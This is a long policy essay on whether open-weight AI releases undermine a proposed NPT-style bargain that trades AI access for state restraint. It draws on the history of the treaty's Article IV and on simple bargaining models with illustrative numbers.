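# Does releasing AI model weights give away what a peaceful-use bargain would trade?

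## The nuclear bargain and open model weights

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, a few member states may keep nuclear weapons, while the rest promise never to acquire them and accept international inspection. On a common reading of the treaty, the states without nuclear weapons got in return help with the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a promise that the armed states would negotiate towards disarmament.

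Several writers on AI policy have proposed a similar trade. The states whose companies build the most capable AI models, chiefly the United States and China, would share access to AI with states that build no such models. In exchange, the recipients would accept some restraint, such as inspection or a promise not to train models above a set size. This bargain works only if the leading states have something that others want and cannot easily get elsewhere. But some developers already publish capable models that anyone can download for free. If this gives away what the bargain would trade, the leading states may have little left to offer.

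### Who promised what in 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect on 5 March 1970. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, counts 191 parties, more than any other arms control treaty except the Chemical Weapons Convention. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

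The official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

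Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Article II commits the other parties not to receive, build or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help in building them. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards then cover all the nuclear material in that state's peaceful activities. These safeguards are checks meant to catch any diversion of material to weapons. Article III also forbids any party to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Article IV preserves every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to help one another use it. Article VI commits them to negotiate in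 good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The treaty's text does not use the word "bargain". The name comes from reading the articles together, and readers disagree about who gave what in exchange for what. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes, describes the "Grand Bargain" as the exchange of Article II for Article VI, in which most states renounce nuclear weapons and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states pursue disarmament. That version leaves out peaceful technology. Analysts at BASIC, a London think tank on nuclear policy, describe three interlocking pillars (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses). They worry that governments increasingly treat the pillars as separable, which in their view is eroding the treaty's authority. A lecture on the teaching site Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) calls the picture of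 three equal pillars "diplomatically convenient". According to the lecture, that picture hides a conflict between two fears that drove the negotiations, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states and an arms race between the superpowers.

The AI proposals borrow mainly the peaceful-use part of this arrangement, so the dispute applies to them too. If states did not give up the bomb in exchange for access to reactors, the nuclear precedent supports the proposals less than its fame suggests.

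The supplier clause in Article III of the NPT makes access conditional by prohibiting supply without safeguards. Suppliers can enforce this condition because the goods are physical. Reactors use up their fuel and buyers have to come back for more, so a supplier that loses confidence in a customer can stop the next shipment.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. Running the model means using them to do arithmetic on the text or images a user supplies. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

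With open weights, the developer publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. In a report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) named Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that had done this, though not always with their most advanced models. The training data and full training method usually stay private, so a recipient can use and alter the model without being able to build its successor.

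With hosted access, by contrast, the model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet through an application such as ChatGPT or an interface that lets their own software send requests. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider keeps a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to sort models into tiers with different access rules, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a user's access, or shut the model down.

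In a bargain between states, the power to revoke access matters most, and companies already use something like it to exclude particular countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the countries that the main providers excluded as of January 2025. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Russia, or in parts of Ukraine. Anthropic did not offer its Claude models in nine states. Meta's Llama 3.1, which had published weights, was widely available worldwide, though availability depended on the platform offering it. None of these exclusions enforced a treaty, but they show that a host can restrict a service by country.

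Once somebody downloads a model's weights, the host loses its powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, all without the developer's cooperation and possibly without its knowledge. The developer can delete the file from its own site and change the licence for later users, but the copies already downloaded will go on working. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), commissioned by the UK government with contributions from 33 countries, states that there is no way to roll back all copies of a published model, or even to ensure that they all receive safety updates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that because a release is irreversible, its risks and benefits should be weighed beforehand, and that it would be irresponsible to release a model that could help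 non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

The loss of control that comes with releasing weights can benefit the states that receive them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private local use, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a handful of providers among the benefits of open weights. A government negotiating for access to AI would probably ask for much the same things. Dennis and colleagues report that building domestic applications on open models is already a core part of India's national AI programme, IndiaAI. A state with its own copy of the weights also doesn't have to worry that a foreign supplier will cut it off.

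### Two proposals to repeat the trade

The better-known proposal, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), makes the nuclear analogy in its title. President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, offering to promote the peaceful uses of the atom while containing its dangers. O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, first published *Chips for Peace* in Lawfare. It sketches a counterpart for AI that would be led by the United States and its democratic allies and built on three commitments.

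Members would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to common safety standards, and would monitor large providers of computing power to enforce them. Members that gain most from AI would share its benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would work together, using export controls and other tools, to keep non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems. The benefits could include subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. In return, recipient states would regulate AI at home and cooperate against non-members. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

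The design differs from the NPT in one way that favours the poorer states. Its safety rules bind every member, including the United States, whereas Article III of the NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections.

O'Keefe argues that the power to exclude comes from chips. He says the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and he compares control over AI chips and data centres with control over highly enriched uranium. He also names two weaknesses that bear on open weights. Recipients may get "more laissez-faire" technological aid from China, with fewer obligations attached. Badly designed sharing could also let a state defect from the agreement and keep what it had received, and his two examples of such assets are model weights and computing power. His concern is with weights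 that members share under the agreement, but weights that a company has published openly raise the same difficulty before any agreement exists.

The second proposal is much shorter, a single paragraph in a long survey by Dennis and colleagues of reasons and methods for sharing the gains from AI. They start from a collective action problem: all states may be better off under common safety standards, but any one of them may prefer to ignore the standards, particularly if it fears they will hold back its own AI industry. Leading states could change that calculation by making access to the benefits of AI conditional on taking part in international cooperation, including work to reduce risk. Dennis and colleagues say that agreements in this "Grand Bargain" style have succeeded in other fields, and they give as their example a global AI agreement modeled on Atoms for Peace, citing O'Keefe. The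 two proposals are therefore not independent. "Grand Bargain" here means access in exchange for cooperation, which is not the exchange the EU consortium has in mind.

The survey covers a wider range of things the leading states would hand over than O'Keefe's article does. These are the inputs to AI development (computing power, skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and a share of the money. The survey lists open models as one way of providing access.

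The paper also describes a danger to recipients. A leading state could go back on its promise after others had come to rely on it, leaving them more exposed than before, and it could threaten to do so to extract concessions on other matters. In any bargain that rests on hosted access, the power to cut a state off gives the leading state its leverage, but it also gives the recipient a reason to value the offer less than a model it can keep.

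### The argument, and where its parts come from

The case against these proposals is that publishing model weights removes a recipient state's reason to accept restraint and inspection, which is to gain access. Once a developer in a leading state publishes the weights of a capable model, every state has access, including those that have promised nothing, and nobody can take it back from a state that later breaks a promise. The leading state can therefore neither offer access as a reward nor threaten to withdraw it as a penalty.

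Under the NPT, the suppliers' duty falls on governments. An AI company can publish a model's weights without any government deciding to give them away, so a state can lose a bargaining position through a company's choice.

No published work appears to set out this argument in full, though parts of it can be found in writing on other subjects. The most widely shared part is that access can serve as an inducement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security arrangements and concluded that such agreements use shared benefits to attract members. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry. These bodies clearly provide such benefits, but it is harder to establish how many states joined because of them, and the argument about open weights depends on the inducement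 having mattered.

Shared technology is only one of the incentives a treaty could offer. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) list two more, a joint research programme and trade rules under which states that meet a common standard restrict trade in AI products with states that do not. Open weights would only partly weaken the trade rules, because a state outside the scheme could download a model instead of buying one but would still face a barrier when selling AI products to members.

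The point about fulfilment is the one Dennis and colleagues come closest to stating. Among the obstacles to benefit sharing, they list the chance that it "may be redundant" because AI is spreading without any scheme to spread it. Their evidence includes Meta's report of hundreds of millions of downloads of its Llama models across more than 150 countries, and they judged in early 2025 that most of the world could use freely downloadable models near the frontier. They raise this as a doubt about whether aid programmes are needed. Their passage on the Grand Bargain comes some twenty pages earlier, among the motives for sharing, and they do not return to it when discussing redundancy to ask how a redundant offer would affect a negotiator.

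The last part of the argument, the loss of leverage, comes from the US government, which was concerned with rivals rather than recipients. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to slow the development of military AI in what it calls countries of concern. NTIA warned that widely available weights could let those countries get round the restrictions, since they could have models that perform about as well without the same investment in semiconductors. The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to sign an agreement, because a free model improves what it gets if it refuses. But it applies only if the free model performs about as well as the one on offer. If the free model is far behind, a state that refuses the bargain still goes without the better one.

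## The argument as a bargaining problem

Whether a free model ruins the leading states' offer depends on how soon it arrives, how good it is, and what else those states can put on the table. Four premises carry the argument that it does:

1. Recipient states want access to capable AI.
2. Leading states can withhold that access, and can therefore attach conditions to it.
3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withhold that model any longer.
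4. Leading states have nothing else to offer that recipients want.

If all four premises hold, a release leaves the leading states with nothing to trade for restraint. The premise about published weights is close to true by definition, but it covers only one model, and the conclusion is about access in general. To reach that conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that nothing else is on offer, which is the easiest of the four to doubt.

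### When a state joins

Call the trade of AI access for restraint an access bargain. Let B be the value to a recipient state of everything it gets under the bargain, and C the cost to it of the restraint. Let O be the value of what the state would have if it refused, which bargaining theorists call its outside option. The state joins if

B − O > C

A government's incentive to sign depends on the difference between B and O, not on B alone. A government that expects AI to transform its hospitals and tax office still has no reason to sign if it expects the same from a model it can download. Publishing weights raises O and leaves B unchanged.

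Restraint includes hosting inspectors and forgoing any model the state would otherwise have trained, so some states give up much more than others. A country with no prospect of building a frontier model gives up almost nothing by promising not to build one, so a small inducement should be enough to win its signature. But the leading states would also offer little for that signature. The promises worth bargaining for come from states that could plausibly do something dangerous, and those states give up more by making them.

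Leading states also have a condition for joining. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival powers deciding whether to pause frontier AI together. A joint pause would lower the risk of catastrophe and development costs for both, but each is tempted to carry on in secret, so each must pay to monitor the other. Gan finds that cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Inspection would similarly reduce the gains from an access bargain.

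In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) set the value of keeping to an agreement at 1. They calculate the value of breaking it by multiplying the value of winning the race that follows by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and by the defector's chance of winning. A state gains by breaking the agreement if the product is above 1. If a win is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, that requires roughly a 74 per cent chance of winning. They apply the same test to joining the agreement, and find that a state that is far ahead may prefer to race. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, for example, the same figures give 1.08. Aarne and Petrie propose that the laggard make a concession that raises the agreement's value to the leader.

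In an access bargain, the leader makes a concession to other states, most of which have no chance of winning an AI race. Those states are tempted to refuse the bargain because they might get the same access without giving anything in return.

### The value of promised access to one model

Suppose a leading state promises a recipient the use of one particular model, starting today. The value of the promise depends on how long the recipient would otherwise wait for a freely available model good enough to replace the one on offer.

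The mathematics comes from a model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Commey built it for another purpose, to study whether withholding a dangerous AI model delays attackers more than defenders. In the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at some random time, by developing one, stealing one, or picking up a competitor's release. Commey assumes that the substitute arrives at a constant rate of λ a year, so the chance of its arriving next month doesn't depend on how long the group has already waited. The average wait is then 1/λ years.

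Commey discounts future benefits at a rate ρ a year. A benefit of 1 a year, starting now and lasting forever, is therefore worth 1/ρ today. If the benefit starts only when the substitute arrives, it is worth less, and averaging over all the possible arrival times gives

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This is the value of the outside option, for a state that would get 1 a year from using the model. Subtracting it from 1/ρ leaves 1/(ρ + λ). If the model is worth v a year to the recipient, the promise of immediate access is worth

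v / (ρ + λ)

The possibility that a free substitute will appear effectively raises the recipient's discount rate. A recipient that expects a substitute soon discounts the promise heavily, much as an impatient person discounts a distant payment.

As an example, suppose v is 1, ρ is 0.1 (10 per cent a year), and restraint costs the recipient 0.05 a year. Permanent restraint then costs 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 in total. None of these numbers is an estimate, and the units are arbitrary.

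| Assumed situation | Rate λ | Value of the promise | Cost of restraint | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute will ever appear | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Substitute expected in four months on average | 3 | 0.32 | 0.5 | No |
| Weights already published | no wait | 0 | 0.5 | No |

The promise loses about 97 per cent of its value when the expected wait falls from forever to four months, so publication removes only the remaining 0.32. Under these assumptions, the leading state has lost its leverage well before anyone releases the model, because the recipient already expects a substitute. The break-even rate is 1.9 a year, an average wait of a little over six months, and the recipient signs if the wait is longer. Commey's baseline for defenders is a rate of 0.70, or about 17 months, at which the promise would be worth 1.25 and the state would join. Commey doesn't claim to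 have measured this rate, but the outcome depends on it, so any negotiator needs to know how far free models actually trail the frontier.

The restraint in this example lasts forever, while the advantage a state gets in return lasts a few months. A state that could withdraw would do better to sign, use the model until a free one appeared, and then leave. It would then lose only 0.05/(0.1 + 3), or about 0.016, from its restraint, against a gain of 0.32. Treaties usually require notice before withdrawal, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for the kind of agreement he studies. A notice period of that length would roughly double the loss, to about 0.03, still far below the gain.

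So the prospect of a free model need not stop a state from joining, but it shortens the restraint if the state has a right to leave. The leading state in this example would get about eight months of restraint on average, four while the recipient waits for the substitute and four during its notice period. That may be worth having if the aim is to get through a dangerous period, but it is much less than the NPT's founders wanted.

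Commey acknowledges that his model simplifies in three ways. It assumes that the arrival rate never changes, that access is all or nothing, and that different groups' waits are independent, although in practice one big release would reach everybody on the same day. The all-or-nothing assumption affects the bargain most. If the free model delivered only 90 per cent of the value of the one on offer and never improved, the promise would be worth about 1.29 instead of 0.32, and the state would join after all, because a small lasting advantage is worth more than a large one that disappears within a season. But free models do improve, so a fixed model would not keep its advantage for long.

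### Continuing access to the frontier

A leading state could offer the best current model and replace it whenever a better one comes along. Each model would eventually have a free equivalent, but the recipient would stay ahead of the free models for as long as the arrangement lasted.

Suppose that staying ahead is worth 0.08 a year to the recipient state, less than a tenth of what it gets from having a capable model. Discounted at 10 per cent, the offer is worth 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. That exceeds the 0.5 the state loses through permanent restraint, so it joins. The same state would turn down a single model worth 1 a year if it expected a free equivalent within four months.

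Developers already maintain such a lead. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) reports that weaker models tend to be more open, while closed models run several months ahead of those with published weights. It gives the example of Google, which releases less capable open models alongside its strongest closed ones. A company that follows this pattern gives away its weaker models and keeps its strongest, which is what a continuing offer would consist of.

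The margin in the example is thin, though. If the recipient thinks the lead might vanish permanently, say after ten years on average, the value of the offer falls to 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, which is too little to justify permanent restraint. The lead could vanish because open developers caught up, or because the leading developers began publishing their best models as soon as they finished them. A yearly advantage below 0.05 would also be too small, however long it lasted. Open developers can therefore undermine a continuing offer without reaching the frontier, if they come close enough that the remaining gap is worth less than the restraint.

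A second advantage of a continuing offer is that either side can stop. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a technology race in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. No court enforces the pact, but each side keeps to it because the other would otherwise go back to racing. They find that sharing technology can work where paying the laggard would not, because the leader cannot credibly promise to go on paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

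Stafford and Trager also find that when the rewards for being first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind the leader would rather try to win, and one far behind doesn't threaten the leader enough for it to offer a deal. Open releases may bring a distant laggard close enough to be offered a deal, or bring a closer one so near that it no longer wants one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a related model and finds that in a moderately adversarial competition, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. If published weights help it catch up, the leader must also offer more in return for its restraint.

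Both papers concern rivals who could win, so their results apply more to a middle-sized power with its own laboratories than to a state that only wants to use AI. The second kind of state cannot credibly threaten to resume racing, so that threat does not protect it against the broken promises that Dennis and colleagues warned of. That risk makes a continuing offer worth less. If a broken promise leaves the recipient with nothing while its own restraint continues, the offer is worth 0.8 times the probability that the leader keeps its word, and the recipient should sign only if it thinks that probability is above 62.5 per cent.

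### Weights raise the value of chips

Leading states can offer more than model weights, contrary to the argument's premise, because a model does nothing until somebody runs it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates publishing a model from giving people usable access to it. It divides access into resourcing, which includes the computing infrastructure needed to serve the weights, technical usability, and utility. It compares two open-weight models with two closed ones and finds similar access considerations for all four.

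Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, as with cars and petrol. Model weights and computing power (compute) are complements, so when the price of one falls, buyers usually want more of the other.

Suppose a recipient state is offered a data centre that, with a capable model running on it, would produce services worth 1 a year. If the model's owner charges 0.6 a year, the data centre is worth 0.4 a year to the state. Once someone publishes an equally good model, the fee disappears and the data centre is worth 1 a year. At an assumed discount rate of 10 per cent, its total value rises from 4 to 10. The release weakens the bargaining position of the model's owner and strengthens that of the chip supplier. Where one country is home to both, as the United States largely is, a release moves leverage from one of its industries to another.

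This works only if the recipient can't get chips just as easily elsewhere, and only if the supplier's government controls where they go. It also depends on everything else a data centre needs. Dennis and colleagues argue that a large amount of one input to AI development may be of little use without the others, and that advanced chips do limited good in a country that lacks people who know how to use them. They add that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. Releasing weights alone therefore gives a poor state less than it appears to, and a package of chips, training and internet connections might attract such a state even when the model is free.

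A government can also stop selling compute, which it cannot do with weights it has released. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls preserve leverage over the most critical points of the supply chain, such as the equipment for making advanced semiconductors, but can no longer determine who leads in AI, partly because open-weight releases spread capability around the world. The essay is about rivalry between the United States and China, but its distinction also holds for recipients, since a supplier may lose control over who has a good model and still control who can run one at scale.

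### One releaser is enough

Companies in several countries build capable models, and a recipient needs only one of them to publish its weights. The leading state is therefore not the only possible source, although the argument so far has treated it that way.

In Commey's model, if substitutes can come from several independent sources, each with its own constant rate, the recipient's overall rate is the sum of those rates. Four developers who would each publish an adequate model after 16 months on average have a rate of 0.75 per year each, or 3 per year together. The average wait for the earliest release is then four months, the same figure that made the offer fail in the worked example.

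Suppose a leading state persuades three of the four developers to hold back. The rate falls to 0.75, the value of the promise rises from 0.32 to about 1.18, and the recipient signs. Partial withholding therefore helps, provided the remaining developer is no more eager to publish than the others. If that developer alone would publish within four months on average, restraint by the other three raises the value of the promise only from about 0.19 to 0.32, which is still too low for the recipient to sign. Once any developer has published, the value is zero for every supplier, including those who gave something up to keep their own models closed.

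This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, so the most willing member decides for all. The last supplier outside the bargain would have the strongest motive to release its weights, because doing so would attract developers and governments around the world while its competitors were bound by conditions. The leading states would have to restrain that supplier. Nuclear exporters also faced rivals willing to sell on easier terms.

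Some suppliers openly favor letting models spread. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership will depend less on any one frontier model than on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector of the economy. It presents this as good for competition and for Americans' control over the technology they rely on. Companies and governments with that view expect wide adoption to bring them influence, so they don't see a release as giving up a bargaining chip and would gain little from an agreement under which everyone held back.

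A rival state can spoil the bargain without releasing any weights, by offering an adequate alternative on easier terms. O'Keefe's worry about laissez-faire technological aid from China applies equally to hosted access with no conditions attached. Publishing weights is the easiest way to provide such an alternative to every state at once.

Releasing weights does not weaken offers that the releaser cannot match. If a developer eager to release its models is six months behind the frontier and has no chips to spare, its releases make promises of access to six-month-old models useless in a bargain. The leading states can still offer access to frontier models or a share of a data centre, unless the same competition develops over those offers.

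### Restraint over what

The worked example treated restraint as a single thing with a value, but it matters a great deal whether the restraint covers capabilities that are already public or ones nobody has built yet.

A promise not to acquire a model becomes pointless once its weights are on the internet. A government could keep the promise while its citizens download the file, and inspectors would have nothing to count. Even a generous inducement to make such a promise would therefore achieve nothing. A state can still promise not to attack hospitals with a published model, and that promise means as much or as little as it would with any other weapon, but there is no longer a host who can watch for violations.

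States can still bargain over restraint on later capabilities after model weights are released. A state that has downloaded every open model can still agree not to train a larger one, or to let inspectors into its data centres. Most of the serious proposals take this form. Finke, for example, assumes an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model and raises the cap when certain conditions are met. The cap would not affect existing models, public or private. Finke points out that it would not halt progress either, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the limit.

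Finke's main worry about outsiders also concerns the future. He bases the length of the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit, which would make it roughly equal to the leaders. A published model does not by itself put a state in that position, but it may help if the state's engineers learn from the model or use it to write code and generate training data.

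Past releases could raise or lower what a state would want in return for future restraint. They may raise it because a state with a good open model to build on has better prospects of its own and gives up more by stopping. They may lower it because a state with a free model that meets most of its needs has less reason to spend money on training one, and gives up less by promising not to. If the yearly cost in the worked example fell from 0.05 to 0.02, permanent restraint would cost 0.2 in total, and the promise of one frontier model with a four-month lead, valued at 0.32, would be enough to secure it. Releases seem likelier to lower what is needed for states that only ever wanted to use AI, and probably raise it for states with ambitions of their own.

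Withholding future releases can matter to an agreement even if nobody offers them as a reward. In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader. In his illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch up, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Gan shows that cutting the flow of knowledge lengthens the catch-up time further.

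The leader has those months to discover and answer a secret breakout, so they determine how much monitoring an agreement needs. This time shrinks during a pause because the follower's computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below six months after two years, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be supported after about 19 months. Gan does not model open weights separately, and his numbers describe a scenario, not any actual pair of countries. But if published weights are one way that knowledge spreads, a leader that keeps publishing them during a pause shortens its own time to respond.

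### Redundant gifts and useful ones

Where access spreads without any agreement, the gap between B and O closes, so the redundancy objection of Dennis and colleagues should worry a negotiator more than an aid agency. An agency that gives people something they would have had anyway wastes some money, but a negotiator who offers it gets nothing in return. Besides downloads, Dennis and colleagues point to falling prices for hosted access and to cheaper computing, and they observe that most people will never need to build an AI system to benefit from one.

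In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Running a published model also costs money. Free weights may immediately make an access offer redundant for a rich state with its own data centres. But a poor state could gain more from subsidised use of a hosted model than from a free file it can't afford to run. The older the free model and the cheaper it is to run, the more this comparison depends on who pays for the electricity.

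The case for treating benefits as trades starts from the variety of benefits on offer. A leading state can offer each partner something different, such as cash, cheap electricity, monitored use of a frontier model, or a say in how the next one is tested, and it can ask for something different from each in return. Dennis and colleagues describe an exchange in which a lagging state cuts its own AI spending and receives a share of AI's proceeds and useful technologies. If the leading state credibly committed to sharing them, the lagging state might gain more from this exchange than from entering a risky race. A leading state that fears giving away too much might share models a generation or two behind its best, which would reduce its lead only slightly.

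Open weights do most to undermine the easy, cautious concession of sharing a model one generation old. If free models trail the frontier by about one generation, that offer gives the recipient nothing it lacks. The leading state must then either share something closer to its best model, which is riskier, or offer chips and money. A bargain is still possible, but the leading state has to give up more. Trading benefits for restraint also creates a perverse incentive, since a state may start an AI programme it doesn't need in order to be rewarded for stopping. Published weights add to this problem by making it easier for a state to look threatening.

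Supporters of open release can answer that this argument is too quick to count the gift as a loss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefit sharing and the diffusion of power among the advantages of open weights, which it says spread the capacity to develop, evaluate, govern and benefit from AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. On this view, the purpose of the release is to give recipients a better outside option, and a treaty that depended on denying them one would not deserve their signature. This moral reply leaves open whether the restraint is worth having and how else anyone would obtain it.

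A more practical reply is that gifts build the trust a treaty needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing information on AI safety would signal cooperative intentions and a wish to avoid a race. Its Cold War parallel concerns the Soviet Union and permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also reverses the unilateralist's curse, arguing that if a single state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it.

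The nuclear record gives this only partial support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI scholars have drawn from nuclear history, reports that sharing the more complex nuclear safety and security technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In those cases, trust had to come before the sharing. The review also cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. If that is right, an exchange of technology may have eased the treaty's passage without being the reason the superpowers wanted it.

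Published weights are also an odd sort of gift, because they go to everyone, including rivals, and the giver is usually a company with commercial reasons for giving. A government looking for signs of goodwill in a release by Meta would learn something about Meta's strategy but not much about Washington's. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests refining Stafford and Trager's model, which treats shared knowledge as an amount, to account for what kind of knowledge a developer shares and how. That distinction matters here because safety techniques shared along with help in using them are probably better evidence of the giver's intentions than a file on a public server.

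Still, because a release is irrevocable, it could ease the recipient's main doubt about a continuing offer, which is whether the leader will keep its word. In the worked example, the recipient would sign only if it put the chance of that above 62.5 per cent. If a record of releases raised its confidence from 50 to 70 per cent, the value of the offer would rise from 0.4 to 0.56, and the recipient would sign instead of refusing. The government making the promise would have to release the models itself or clearly back their release. The releases would also have to exclude frontier models, because otherwise the government would have nothing left to promise.

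## What Article IV promised, and how much of it open weights supply

Publishing a model can meet states' demand for access only if it supplies what they are asking for. There is no AI treaty modeled on the NPT to define those demands, but the record of the nuclear negotiations shows, clause by clause, what states without the technology wanted and how much of it they won.

### A freedom and a claim to help

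Article IV has two paragraphs. The first, in the text UNODA publishes, protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II". No party may interpret another article of the treaty as taking this right away. Articles I and II forbid spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons, so the right covers only peaceful programmes.

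Under paragraph 2, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses, and each has a right to take part in that exchange. Parties able to do so must also co-operate in developing those uses further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty. They must do this with regard for the needs of developing areas. The paragraph sets no amounts, prices or deadlines.

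Paragraph 1 of Article IV protects a freedom, which does not by itself oblige anyone to help. Paragraph 2 gives parties a claim to help, though a loosely worded one. A company that publishes a model removes an obstacle to using it, but it need not help anyone use it.

### Who pressed for a duty to help

Mohamed Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) traces the wording of Article IV draft by draft. Shaker served in Egypt's delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, so he writes from the side that wanted help with peaceful nuclear technology.

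In August 1966 the committee's eight non-aligned members asked for explicit assurances that developing countries would get more help with their nuclear programmes. A year later the United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts that offered much less. The drafts gave parties a right to take part in the exchange of information and to contribute to peaceful uses, but gave no state a duty to do either until Mexico, Nigeria, Italy and Chile got the text changed.

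Mexico proposed that parties able to contribute should have "the duty to contribute, according to their ability", especially in states without nuclear weapons. Canada's delegate worried that suppliers would have to comply with every request, and Britain's delegate worried that some countries would expect to "receive for nothing what other countries have worked hard to produce". The Americans thought the wording was too sweeping. The superpowers' next draft, in January 1968, required parties able to contribute only to "co-operate in contributing", which Shaker considers weaker than a plain duty to contribute.

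Mexico's own delegate called the proposed duty a true legal obligation, but an imperfect one whose effect would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. He also explained that "ability" included legal ability, because private owners held patents on much of the knowledge. Governments in an access bargain would face the same difficulty, since companies own the models.

Nigeria's delegate argued that a right to take part in an exchange means little if the other states have not promised to take part. He proposed the words "undertake to facilitate". The superpowers left these words out of their joint draft of March 1968, then accepted them that spring at the UN General Assembly while keeping the original right. The American representative there described sharing as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by others able to contribute.

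Italy was more interested in goods. It had nearly exhausted its hydroelectric resources, imported much of its fuel, and was building reactors that needed enriched uranium, which came mostly from the United States. Its delegate said that states without nuclear weapons must be able to count on a supply of raw materials at all times, or they would have no practical access to modern technology. Italy did not get this guarantee, but the superpowers added "equipment" and "materials" to the exchange. The General Assembly's resolution commending the treaty also included a line that signatories "will be able to acquire" both.

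Chile's delegate pointed out that unless co-operation favoured less developed countries, the countries that already had the most would get even more. The clause on developing areas met his concern.

Other requests failed. Romania wanted the right in paragraph 1 to apply "on a basis of equality", which Canada's delegate thought redundant given "without discrimination". Switzerland suggested a binding commitment to share the civilian by-products of weapons research, but the treaty mentions them only in its preamble. Brazil tried twice to extend the right to cover nuclear explosives for civil uses.

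The final text of Article IV was much stronger than the August 1967 draft, but several delegations still found it too weak. India's delegation saw no binding commitment in it. The Belgian delegate warned that if the military division between states spread to civilian technology, states would begin to question the treaty itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not think the article would compel the United States to start costly programmes or meet every request.

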